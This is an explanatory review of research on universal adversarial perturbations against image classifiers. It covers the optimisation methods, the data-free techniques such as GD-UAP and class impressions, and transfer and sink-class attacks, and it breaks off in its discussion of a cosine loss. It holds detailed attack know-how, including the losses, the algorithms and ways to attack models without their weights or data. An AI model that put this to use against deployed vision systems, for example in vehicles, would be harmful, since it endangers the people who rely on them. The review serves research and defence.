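# Three open problems for universal adversarial perturbations: training data, model access and class discrimination

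## What a universal perturbation is and why three problems were singled out

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed, small pattern that changes an image classifier's prediction on most of the images it is added to. Researchers had known since 2013 about adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In those early attacks, the attacker needed the network at hand to solve a new optimisation problem for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that a single pattern could fool a network on most natural images. Once the attacker has the pattern, they can attack a new image just by adding the pattern to it.

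Write k(x) for the class that the classifier assigns to image x, and v for the perturbation. The definition sets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε  and  P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that v may have. The probability is taken over the distribution of natural images, and δ is the share of them on which the attacker tolerates failure. Most work in the field measures size by the largest change to any pixel value and sets ε = 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may become anything from 110 to 130. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried Euclidean length, with a budget of 2,000, where an average image has a length of about 50,000. A larger budget makes the attack easier, so results at different budgets are not comparable.

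The usual measure of success is the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changes when the attacker adds v. The measure ignores whether the prediction was right to begin with. Take five invented images:

| True class | Prediction before | Prediction after | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | towel | yes |
| bus | bus | bus | no |
| cup | bowl | towel | yes |
| wolf | husky | wolf | yes |
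| pear | pear | towel | yes |

Four of the five predictions change, so the fooling ratio is 80%, but accuracy falls only from three in five to two in five. The cup was already misclassified, and the wolf counts as a success for the attacker even though the perturbation corrected the classifier's mistake. The fooling ratio can therefore exceed the loss of accuracy, and the gap is widest for classifiers that make many mistakes on clean images.

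### Why one pattern can affect every image

Photographs of a bus and of a pear have little in common pixel by pixel, so it is odd that one pattern should disturb the classification of both. A linear classifier removes much of the oddity. Suppose that the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score w·x, and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered the perturbation ε sign(w), which adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Then

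w·(x + ε sign(w)) = w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|

The second term on the right does not contain x, so the perturbation raises the score of every photograph by the same amount. No other perturbation within the budget raises it further.

That amount can be very large, because it grows with the number of pixels while the budget per pixel stays fixed. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.001 and ε is 10, each value contributes only 0.01 to the score, but together they add about 1,505. A pattern of the same strength with random signs typically shifts the score by only about 4, because its contributions mostly cancel.

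Adding ε sign(w) shifts every image's score by the same amount, but it doesn't make the model misclassify every image. It moves B images into A if their scores are close enough to zero, and pushes A images deeper into A. The harmful direction depends on which side of the boundary the image is on, so the corresponding formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes the sign of w·x. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, but this required adding the pattern to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other. Using the same pattern for both would have caused errors on only one of the digits.

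This restriction is much weaker when there are many classes. A linear classifier with a thousand classes computes a score for each, and v shifts each score by a constant. If one class gains much more than the rest, images of the other 999 tend to be classified as that class. Goodfellow and colleagues correctly caution that a single perturbation can rarely line up with the weights of all the classes at once, but a universal attack can work by favoring just one. Something similar happens in deep networks. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced how their perturbation changed the labels assigned by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, they found that images from most classes were assigned to a few "dominant labels", although their method did not require this.

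Deep networks are not linear, though, and the analogy has been relied on too heavily. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the path from an image to its adversarial version than along a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network behaves linearly around the image. The linear case shows how universal perturbations are possible, but explaining why deep networks have them requires separate evidence.

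Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed, for many images, the shortest perturbation that reaches the class boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. In a two-class linear classifier, all these perturbations lie along one line. In the image classifier CaffeNet, they vary more in direction but are concentrated in a small part of the space. A random vector of length 2,000 from the 100 leading directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space. The universal perturbation of that length fooled 85%. So the boundaries around different images share directions, and a good choice among those directions accounts for a large part of the effect.

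### Computing the pattern, and how many images it takes

The algorithm in that paper starts with v = 0 and a set of images. For each image in turn, it adds the current v and compares the prediction with the one for the clean image. If the prediction has changed, the algorithm leaves v as it is. Otherwise it computes the smallest addition to v that takes the perturbed image over a class boundary. The authors used their earlier method, DeepFool, for this step. DeepFool treats the class scores as linear around the current point, estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class, and moves towards the nearest boundary.

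The algorithm then adds the new push to the running total v and projects the result back within the budget ε. Under the usual measure of size, this means limiting every value to between −ε and ε. Suppose v is (6, −4) on two pixels and the next image needs a push of (7, −3). The sum is (13, −7), which a budget of 10 reduces to (10, −7). After this reduction, the image may no longer be over the boundary, and a push for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes through the set. It stops when the fooling ratio on the set exceeds the chosen target.

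The procedure requires gradients and images but not true labels, since it uses the network's own prediction on the clean image as the reference. The perturbation it produced fooled far more images than the sum of perturbations computed separately for each image did at comparable sizes.

They ran the algorithm on 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested the results on 50,000 validation images not used in the computation. At a budget of 10, the fooling ratio ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The patterns barely overfitted. GoogLeNet's fooling ratio, for example, was 80.8% on the images used for the computation and 78.9% on the validation set. In a small outside check, *Out of the Black Box* (2018) found that the published VGG-19 pattern changed the prediction on 75 of 100 random validation images, about what one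 would expect from a 77.8% fooling ratio in a sample of that size.

Ten thousand images is about ten per class. Using fewer lowers the fooling ratio, but with 500 images, less than one per class, it still exceeded 30% on GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, reduced the number of images needed much further by looking for the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers, without using the class boundary.

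For a small perturbation v, the change in a layer's output is approximately J(x)v, where the Jacobian matrix J(x) records how strongly each output of the layer responds to each pixel. Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked these matrices for a batch of images and searched for the v within the size limit that makes the combined change largest. This v is called a singular vector of the stacked matrix. Storing the matrix for 64 images would take roughly 30 terabytes, so they used a power method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. The method multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result, and repeats until the vector barely changes. Automatic differentiation computes these products without storing the matrix.

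| Method | Network | Images used | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | GoogLeNet | 500 | over 30% |
| Same | GoogLeNet | 10,000 | 78.9% |
| Same | VGG-19 | 10,000 | 77.8% |
| Same, rerun by Khrulkov and Oseledets | VGG-19 | 128 | about 20% |
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | VGG-19 | 16 | 56% |
| Same | VGG-19 | 64 | 60% |
| Same | VGG-16 | 64 | 52% |
| Same | ResNet50 | 64 | 44% |

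Their abstract claims a fooling ratio of more than 60% from 64 images. That holds for VGG-19 with the best choice of norm for measuring the layer's disturbance, where the ratio levelled off at roughly 63%, but the other two networks fell well short. By their reading of the earlier paper's curve, the boundary-based algorithm would need about 3,000 images to reach 60%, though that curve is for GoogLeNet and their own figure is for VGG-19. The count of 64 also slightly understates the data used, because they compared layers and norms by fooling ratio on the same 50,000 validation images on which they report the result. Additional images hardly helped their method, whereas the boundary-based algorithm kept improving and ended well above it. Still, they established that a useful universal pattern depends on very little that is specific to the training images.

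### What the attacker can see

Both methods require access to the network's internals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and include those who have the model and its parameters but not the training data. Papers on universal perturbations use "white-box" more loosely than NIST does, for any attack computed with the target's weights and gradients.

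An attacker without access to the weights can use a transfer attack or a query attack. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate model that the attacker can inspect, then applies it unchanged to the hidden target. This works to the extent that different networks share weaknesses, and according to *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), earlier research had found similar perturbations across related architectures. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target, for instance through a paid cloud service, and adjusts the perturbation based on the outputs. Some services return a probability for each class, while others return only the top class. An attack that needs only the top class is called a hard-label attack.

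### The survey's three problems

By 2021 the white-box task with training images had become easy. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists a fooling ratio of 97.4% on VGG-16 for a recent method from Zhang's own group, compared with 78.3% for the original algorithm. Both methods used the training images and the network's weights, and both ratios were measured over all classes together. Zhang and colleagues posed three challenges, each of which removes one of these conditions: computing the perturbation without the training data, computing it without the target's weights, and confining its effect to chosen classes.

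They write, without elaborating, that an attacker cannot reasonably count on having the target's training data. The obvious reason is that owners often keep such data private. But an attacker can use other photographs, which are freely available. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, trained perturbations on 20,000 images from ImageNet and then on 20,000 from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes, and tested both on ImageNet classifiers. With a loss that pushes a classifier's scores for perturbed images away from its scores for clean ones, the fooling ratio on VGG-16 was 97.31% using ImageNet and 96.95% using COCO. They concluded that the original training set is unnecessary. But when they optimised the perturbation directly with a margin loss, the average fooling ratio over three networks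 dropped from 88.25% using ImageNet to 77.50% using COCO.

An attacker who has the weights but no usable image is therefore unusual, even if NIST's gray-box category allows for one. Public models give a better reason to study the problem. NIST observes that organisations increasingly rely on pre-trained models, either as they are or after further training on their own data. Anyone can download such a model and have the full weights of a close relative of the target, without ever having seen the private images that the target handles. If the target classifies everyday photographs, the lack of those images matters little, because COCO would do. It could matter a great deal if the target classifies, say, industrial X-rays, and the COCO result does not show how well everyday photographs would work there. However, this argument makes the data problem depend on the access problem. A perturbation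 computed without images on a public model is useful to this attacker only if it also works on the private one, so a high fooling ratio on the public model is weak evidence that the attack would succeed.

The argument about access is easier to justify. Zhang and colleagues point out that in practice an attacker may not have the target's weights, but may have access to a substitute model with similar training data or be able to send queries to the target. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers the same problem in newer systems, where an attacker who fixes a patch to roadside infrastructure may not know which model a passing vehicle runs. Early results had already suggested that an attack might work without this knowledge. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern on VGG-19 that fooled each of five other networks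 on more than half of the images.

Class control differs from the other two problems because it concerns the attacker's aim rather than the attacker's means. Zhang and colleagues argue that users soon notice a perturbation that disrupts everything, because the results are wrong for images of every class. One that disrupted only pedestrians, for example, could go unnoticed for longer and do more harm. The argument comes from earlier work by Zhang, Benz and two co-authors, who had built such a perturbation. It assumes, loosely, that ordinary universal perturbations affect every class alike, but in their survey's passage on defences, Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that some classes suffer more than others. With an ordinary perturbation, though, the attacker can't choose which classes suffer most.

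The concern about conspicuousness also depends on how the attack reaches the image. An attacker who can see each image and decide whether to alter it doesn't need a selective pattern, because they can perturb only the images of pedestrians. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes, for tissue slides, between class-specific perturbations, which require the attacker to know the slide's class, and universal ones, which require no knowledge of the slide. A selective perturbation is useful when the pattern has to cover everything the camera sees, as a film over the lens would, and the attacker cannot switch it on and off.

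Selective attacks again increase the need for data. The loss functions that Weng and colleagues describe for these attacks have one term for images of the attacked classes and another for images of the classes to spare, so the attacker needs images of both kinds, sorted by class.

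## Computing a perturbation with no images by overdriving the network's layers

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs images because each step pushes a particular image over a class boundary. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) instead looked for a pattern that, as the only input, makes the network's layers respond as strongly as possible. They expected this pattern to also overwhelm the content of any photograph it was added to. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) developed the idea into a method called GD-UAP in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

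### The loss

Both methods attack convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a texture. A step called ReLU then sets the negative responses to zero. The numbers that remain are the layer's activations, and the next layer computes weighted sums of them. Write lᵢ(v) for the activations of layer i when the network receives only the perturbation v, and ‖lᵢ(v)‖ for their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). GD-UAP looks for the v within the budget that minimises

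Loss(v) = −log( ‖l₁(v)‖ · ‖l₂(v)‖ · … · ‖l_K(v)‖ ) = −Σ log ‖lᵢ(v)‖

Suppose a network has two layers with norms of 4 and 9. The loss is −(log 4 + log 9) = −3.58. Doubling the smaller norm gives −(log 8 + log 9) = −4.28, and doubling the larger gives −(log 4 + log 18), which is also −4.28. Either change lowers the loss by log 2, or about 0.69. If the method added the norms instead, the same changes would lower the loss by 4 and 9, and the optimiser would favour the layer with the larger norm. With the logarithm, no layer dominates just because its activations are on a larger scale. Mopuri and Garg report that multiplying the layers' activations worked better than adding them, but give no figures.

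Weighting all layers equally assumes that they matter equally. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *TRM-UAP*, arguing that shallow layers detect generic patterns that many networks share. They obtained higher fooling ratios by leaving deeper layers out of the loss.

Fast Feature Fool uses the same form of loss, but with each layer's mean activation instead of the norm. For the same mean, the norm is higher when a few activations are very strong. For example, the activations 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, 0, 0, 0 both have a mean of 1, but their norms are 2 and 4. When Mopuri and colleagues compared the two versions on three networks, the norm gave fooling ratios 1.3 to 5.1 points higher. They used training images in the loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much the norm helps without them.

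### Why strong activations lead to wrong answers

On a clean photograph, a filter for stripes responds where there are stripes. The perturbation makes it respond elsewhere too, and the next layer adds these false responses into its weighted sums along with the real ones. That layer's output is then partly wrong, and the error can grow from layer to layer. Mopuri and colleagues measured this on VGG-16 by dividing the size of the change in each layer's activations by the size of the clean activations. The ratio rose steadily with depth. At the input to the final classification layer it was 0.87 for a perturbation computed with no information about the data, and 3.17 for one computed with training images. The fooling ratios were 45% and 78%. (Their value for a random pattern, 0.0006, is hard to reconcile with the 8.6% of predictions that the pattern changed.)

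This argument has a gap, because the loss measures the network's response to v alone, whereas the attack adds v to a photograph x. In a linear network this would not matter, since the response to x + v would equal the response to x plus the response to v. Mopuri and colleagues found that, at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the change v caused in an image's features differed in size from the response to v alone, so the network was not behaving linearly. But the two quantities rose together during optimisation. The method depends on this correlation, which they showed for one network.

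A large change in the features does not necessarily change the predicted class. Doubling every logit, for instance, leaves the top class unchanged. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, help explain why the prediction usually does change. They compared a network's response to a perturbed image with its responses to the image alone and to the perturbation alone. In the deep layers, the perturbed image's features pointed in nearly the same direction as the perturbation's, so the network in effect classifies the perturbation and treats the photograph as background. They found this mainly for their own perturbation, but GD-UAP's behaved similarly, with a weaker effect in the last few layers.

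### The saturation check and the priors

Both methods start from random noise. At each step they move the pixel values in the direction that lowers the loss, then cut any value beyond ±10 back to the limit. Many values soon reach the limit, where further outward steps have no effect. Fast Feature Fool therefore rescales the perturbation to between −5 and 5 every 300 steps, which keeps the pattern but gives the values room to change. Late in the run, the values may not reach the limit again within 300 steps, in which case rescaling interrupts useful progress.

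After each step, GD-UAP computes the share of the perturbation's values that are at the limit. It halves the perturbation only if that share has grown by less than 0.00001 since the previous step, which for a 224 by 224 colour image means at most one more value at the limit.

Mopuri and colleagues also let the optimisation use facts about the data, which they call priors. Without a prior, the network receives only values between −10 and 10 during the computation, although in the attack it will receive photographs with values from 0 to 255. The range prior therefore supplies random noise with the same mean as the training data and a spread that puts 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. The method adds v to crops of this noise, some of them blurred or rotated, and maximises the activations for the sum. The data prior does the same with real training images.

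### Fooling ratios by network

The table gives fooling ratios in per cent at a budget of 10 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The attacker always computed the perturbation on the network under attack. The last column shows results for the boundary-based algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with 10,000 training images.

| Network | Random pattern | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no prior | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, data prior | Boundary-based |
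|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 80.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| VGG-F | 12.6 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | – | 29.8 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 84.0 |

CaffeNet is a close variant of AlexNet, and later papers list its results under AlexNet's name. Fast Feature Fool did well on CaffeNet and VGG-F, which are both small, but much worse on the deeper networks. Without a prior, GD-UAP was slightly worse than Fast Feature Fool on VGG-16 and VGG-19. Its whole gain over Fast Feature Fool on those two networks came from using noise as a prior, which added 18 and 24 points.

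The boundary-based algorithm fooled ResNet-152 on 84% of images. Maximising activations mostly failed to exploit this weakness, which is why the network looks robust in the data-free columns. Averaging over so many layers may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues reached 67.5% on this network without real training images after cutting the deepest 70% of layers from the part of their loss that rewards positive activations, though they also made other changes.

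The range prior is useful only with a loss of this kind. When Mopuri and colleagues gave the same noise to the boundary-based algorithm, the resulting perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 10.6% of images, about the same as a random pattern. A perturbation computed to move noise across class boundaries evidently does little to move photographs across them.

Sam and co-authors (2019) tried another variant, the dilate loss. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it maximises the Euclidean norm of a layer's responses before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Responses of 3 and −4 then count as 5, where GD-UAP would count them as 3. This rewards the perturbation for suppressing features as well as exciting them, and a suppressed feature can also mislead later layers. The survey lists a fooling ratio of 52.0% on VGG-19, between Fast Feature Fool's 43.6% and GD-UAP's 64.7%. The order is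 the same when the VGG-19 perturbations are used against GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. However, GD-UAP reached 64.7% with the range prior and only 40.7% without it, so the ranking is weak evidence about which loss is better.

### Two sets of figures for GD-UAP

Later papers report different results for GD-UAP. The survey lists 63.1% on VGG-16 and 37.3% on ResNet-152, whereas Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, list 90.0% and 46.0%. The survey's figures are the original paper's results with the range prior. Lee and colleagues' figures match, to the second decimal, those of Liu and colleagues, who got theirs by rerunning GD-UAP in PyTorch. Liu and colleagues say they made its setup consistent with that of their own method.

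The choice among the original priors cannot explain the gap, since 90.0% is well above the 77.8% that GD-UAP reached on VGG-16 with real training images. The saturation threshold cannot explain it either, because it is the same in both papers. The rerun may have used different trained copies of the networks or different artificial inputs. Liu and colleagues' own method trains on noise and jigsaw-like patterns that become more complex during training, and since GD-UAP's loss is a special case of theirs, they could easily have run it on the same inputs. They don't list the individual changes. In the rerun, the fooling ratio rose by 27 points on VGG-16 and by 23 on VGG-19, but on GoogLeNet it fell from 71.4% to 45.9%.

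How much later methods seem to have improved on GD-UAP depends on which GD-UAP figures are used. A method that trains on artificial jigsaw images scores 89.5% on VGG-16 in both sets of tables, which is 26 points above the original GD-UAP result but slightly below the rerun. Liu and colleagues also report an average of 64.65% for the rerun, although their five figures average 70.88%, the value that Lee and colleagues give.

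### Segmentation and depth estimation

The loss contains no classes or labels, so it applies unchanged to networks that do tasks other than whole-image classification. To compare results across such tasks, Mopuri and colleagues generalised the fooling ratio. They score the network's output on the perturbed image with the task's usual accuracy measure, treating the output on the clean image as the correct answer, and report how far the score falls below perfect.

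A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel and is usually scored by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. With the range prior, the generalised fooling ratio ranged from 35.6% for a ResNet-101-based network to 86.6% for an AlexNet-based one, compared with 9% to 14% for random patterns. The AlexNet-based network's overlap score against the true labels fell from 46.2 to 10.4.

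More information about the data did not always help here, although Mopuri and colleagues say it did. In their results for a segmentation network based on VGG-16, the full training set gave 44.8%, compared with 55.9% for no information. Background makes up about 65% of the pixels in those training images, so the optimisation acts mostly on background features. With a subset of 2,833 images in which background covers less than half of each picture, the figure rose to 66.7%.

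For depth estimation, they attacked Monodepth, which estimates the distance to each point in a single image, on driving scenes from the KITTI dataset. On the ResNet-50 version, the share of pixels with an acceptably accurate estimate fell from 82.9% to 68.8% with no prior and to 46.0% with the range prior. Always predicting the average depth of the training set would score 63.8%. The perturbation computed from training images left more pixels acceptable, 70.8%, but it raised the squared relative error from 1.1 to 10.3, compared with 3.3 for the range prior. It disturbed fewer pixels but made the estimates for some of them very wrong, for instance by making the network miss nearby objects.

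### How many images the data-based algorithm needs to win

Mopuri and Garg compared Fast Feature Fool with the boundary-based algorithm at five sample sizes, from 500 to 10,000 training images. The boundary-based algorithm's fooling ratio rose with each increase in sample size. According to Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, it outperformed Fast Feature Fool only when it had at least 10,000 images.

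That threshold is probably too high. With 10,000 images, the boundary-based algorithm beat Fast Feature Fool by 12 to 34 percentage points, depending on the network, so it must have matched it with far fewer. On GoogLeNet it only had to exceed a fooling rate of 56%, which Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate takes no more than about 3,000 images. Their own method beat Fast Feature Fool on VGG-19 with 16 images, but even with 64 it did worse than GD-UAP using the range prior. Fast Feature Fool had a clearer advantage in speed, taking one to two minutes per network compared with one to four hours for the boundary-based algorithm.

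Mopuri and colleagues also argue that a data-based attack needs the kind of data the target was trained on. When they computed boundary-based perturbations from photographs of places instead of ImageNet images, the fooling ratio on GoogLeNet was only 28%. But Weng and colleagues got nearly equal results with ImageNet and COCO, which shows that the weakness is in that algorithm and not in using images generally.

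GD-UAP had only a small advantage over the boundary-based algorithm in an outside test where the target's data was unfamiliar. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) compared the two attacks on classifiers for Caltech101, a smaller collection of photographs. Its results imply average fooling ratios of about 23% for GD-UAP and 21% for the boundary-based algorithm.

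### The photographs behind the data-free results

Minimising the loss has no natural end point, because activations can always grow, and a lower loss does not guarantee a higher fooling ratio. Both methods therefore check their progress on real photographs. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of the perturbation to save, and do not say where the images came from. For ImageNet classifiers, Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 images from Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Every 200 or 400 steps, GD-UAP adds the current perturbation to these images and measures the fooling ratio. It stops when the ratio no longer improves and returns the best perturbation from the recent checks. Even the results listed under "no prior" relied on these checks.

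The photographs give limited help, because they never enter the loss and are used only to choose among perturbations that the optimisation has already produced. That choice alone could hardly raise the fooling ratio from the 10% or so of a random pattern to 60% or 80%. It could still add several points if the ratio fluctuates late in the run, and neither paper reports the ratio for the last perturbation or for one from a fixed step.

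Mopuri and colleagues defend the check by saying that an attacker could reasonably have 1,000 unrelated images. That is plausible, but it weakens the reason for computing the perturbation without images, because the attacker could use those images in the loss instead of only to choose the result.

Tuning is a less visible way for data to enter the attack. Mopuri and colleagues kept their settings the same across tasks and priors, which limits the problem. Liu and colleagues also check convergence on a substitute dataset, and they choose different layer cut-offs for each network, presumably by comparing fooling ratios on some set of images. Lee and colleagues state that they chose their settings using ImageNet's training set, which a data-free attacker is supposed to lack. Someone attacking a network trained on private images could copy those settings but could not retune them for the new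 network in the same way.

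## Replacing the training images with substitutes

GD-UAP's data-free versions keep photographs out of the loss and use them only to check progress. Other researchers computed the loss on substitutes for the training images the attacker lacks. They tried images reconstructed from the network itself, then photographs from unrelated collections, and finally artificial patterns. With these substitutes, the attacker can optimise directly for a change in the network's prediction, instead of relying on strong activations to cause one.

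### Images reconstructed from the network

A network's weights depend on its training data, so an attacker who has the weights may be able to use them to create substitutes for that data. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network confidently assigns the image to a chosen class, such as "squirrel monkey". They call the result a class impression. It contains patterns typical of the class, scattered across the image at various angles, but doesn't look like a photograph.

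The optimisation maximises the class's logit rather than its probability. The probability depends on all the logits, so the optimiser could raise it just by lowering the other 999, without adding anything that looks like the class. At each step, the method randomly rotates, rescales, crops and recolours the image and adds noise of up to ±10, so that the impression is robust to small disturbances. Before each run, it draws a confidence level between 0.55 and 0.99 and stops when the network reaches that level, which gives a mixture of easy and hard examples. Ten runs for each ImageNet class produce 10,000 images, as many as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used.

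The second stage trains a generator, a small network that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation within ±10. If the target assigns impression x to class c with probability p_c(x), the main part of the generator's loss is

−log(1 − p_c(x + v))

This loss is 2.30 if the perturbation leaves the probability at 0.9, and 0.11 if it reduces the probability to 0.1. A second term rewards the generator when two of its perturbations, added to the same impression, produce different outputs. Without that term, the generator could learn to return the same pattern every time.

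At a budget of 10, the perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 71.6% of validation images and ResNet-152 on 60.7%. GD-UAP with the range prior had reached 63.1% and 37.3%. On the small networks CaffeNet and VGG-F, the gain was 2 points or less. The paper gives both 72.8% and 69.5% for VGG-19. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because it is also the result given for the VGG-19 perturbation on VGG-16. On average, Mopuri and colleagues' fooling rates were about 8 points below those of the boundary-based algorithm with real images, but the gap on ResNet-152 was 23 points.

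The class-impression method changed both the loss and the inputs, so comparing it with GD-UAP doesn't show how much the impressions contributed. The best indirect evidence that they helped is that the boundary-based algorithm failed on noise, which suggests that a loss aimed at the predicted class needs better inputs.

The evidence for the diversity term is weaker. On VGG-F, 95% of the predictions after the attack fell into 212 classes, compared with 173 for the boundary-based algorithm. Mopuri and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity term, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and they don't report results without the term.

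They also tested a defence, retraining a target network for two epochs on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. This lowered the fooling ratio from 75.3% to 62.5%, but a new generator trained against the updated network raised it to 68.7%. Further rounds did not make the network much more robust.

### Comparing the influence of the photograph and the perturbation

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, used photographs from other collections and gave an argument for why these should work. They compared the network's logits for an image a, a perturbation b, and their sum c = a + b. For an ImageNet classifier, each input produces a vector of 1,000 logits, written L_a, L_b and L_c. They measured how closely two such vectors X and Y agree with the Pearson correlation coefficient:

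r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The covariance, cov(X, Y), is the average product of the two vectors' deviations from their means, and σ is the standard deviation. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Here is an invented example with four classes:

| Class | Image alone | Perturbation alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| bus | 2 | 1 | 1 |
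| cup | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| sea lion | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The image's logits have a mean of 3 and deviate from it by (3, −1, −1, −1). The sum's logits have a mean of 4 and deviate from it by (1, −3, −2, 4). Multiplying the deviations class by class and adding the products gives 3 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 4. Dividing this by the product of the two deviation vectors' lengths, about 3.46 and 5.48, gives a correlation of 0.21. The same calculation for the perturbation and the sum gives 0.97. The perturbation therefore accounts for most of the pattern in the sum's logits, and the network predicts "sea lion".

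To test whether the coefficient shows which input determines the prediction, Zhang and colleagues added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and gave the sums to VGG-19. In 445 cases, the predicted class matched that of one of the two photographs, and the coefficient identified that photograph correctly 96% of the time. In the other 555 cases, the network predicted a third class, and the two correlations were closer together.

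They then replaced the second photograph with Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, more than twice the usual perturbation budget, but the photograph's correlation with the sum was still 0.91, and the noise's was low. When they instead added a universal perturbation trained to make the network classify images as "sea lion", the sum correlated mainly with the perturbation, and the photograph's correlation fell close to zero. They concluded that the perturbation contains features of its own and that the photograph acts like noise to it.

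The effect was weaker for universal perturbations that could push images into any wrong class. When the perturbation was computed for a single image, the photograph kept the higher correlation even though the network misclassified it. Zhang and colleagues infer that such a perturbation forms meaningful features only in combination with its own image. In the main paper, all these comparisons with perturbations use one randomly chosen photograph and one network.

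### Sending images to a chosen class without the original data

If the photographs are only background noise, almost any collection should do for training. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a harder task than usual, which was to move images into one sink class chosen in advance. For a substitute image x and sink class t, they minimise

Loss = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Lᵢ(x + v) − Lₜ(x + v), −κ )

The first term is the gap between the strongest other class and the sink class. Once the sink class leads by κ, the image stops contributing, so the optimisation concentrates on images that haven't reached that margin. The gradient step treats the other classes' logits as fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by raising the sink class's logit. This gave a higher fooling ratio on all five networks tested than a version that also pushed the other logits down, but on three of them a smaller share of images reached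 the sink class. On AlexNet, that share fell from 57.6% to 49.4%.

Training ran for 1,000 steps with 32 images each and used "sea lion" as the sink class. With COCO photographs as the training images, 82.9% of ImageNet test images were classified as sea lions on VGG-16, 75.6% on VGG-19, 70.2% on ResNet-152, 62.1% on GoogLeNet and 49.6% on AlexNet. AlexNet's fooling ratio was 90.5%, so the perturbation changed the predictions for most images, but many of them were assigned to other wrong classes. The perturbations contain shapes that a person can recognise as sea lions.

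Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first universal attack of its kind without the original training data. On another network, Inception-V3, it moved 53.4% of images to the sink class, compared with 52% reported for an earlier method that used ImageNet images. The success rate varied considerably with the choice of sink class. When they trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, and attacked VGG-19, an average of 64.5% of images reached the sink class across eight choices, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

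The choice of photographs mattered much less. On GoogLeNet, the fooling ratio averaged 77.7% with ImageNet, 76.8% with COCO, 76.7% with Pascal VOC and 76.4% with Places365. The share of images classified as the sink class was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four collections. These comparisons use the same method on the same task, and they are the paper's strongest evidence that an attacker does not need the original images.

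### The cosine loss and jigsaw images

The 2020 method had two limits. It still needed real photographs, and its loss for pushing images into any wrong class required their true labels, which tied it to the original training set. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues removed both requirements. Their new loss is the cosine similarity between the logits for the clean image and those for the perturbed one:

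Loss(v) = L(x)·L(x + v) / ( ‖L(x)‖ ‖L(x + v)‖ )

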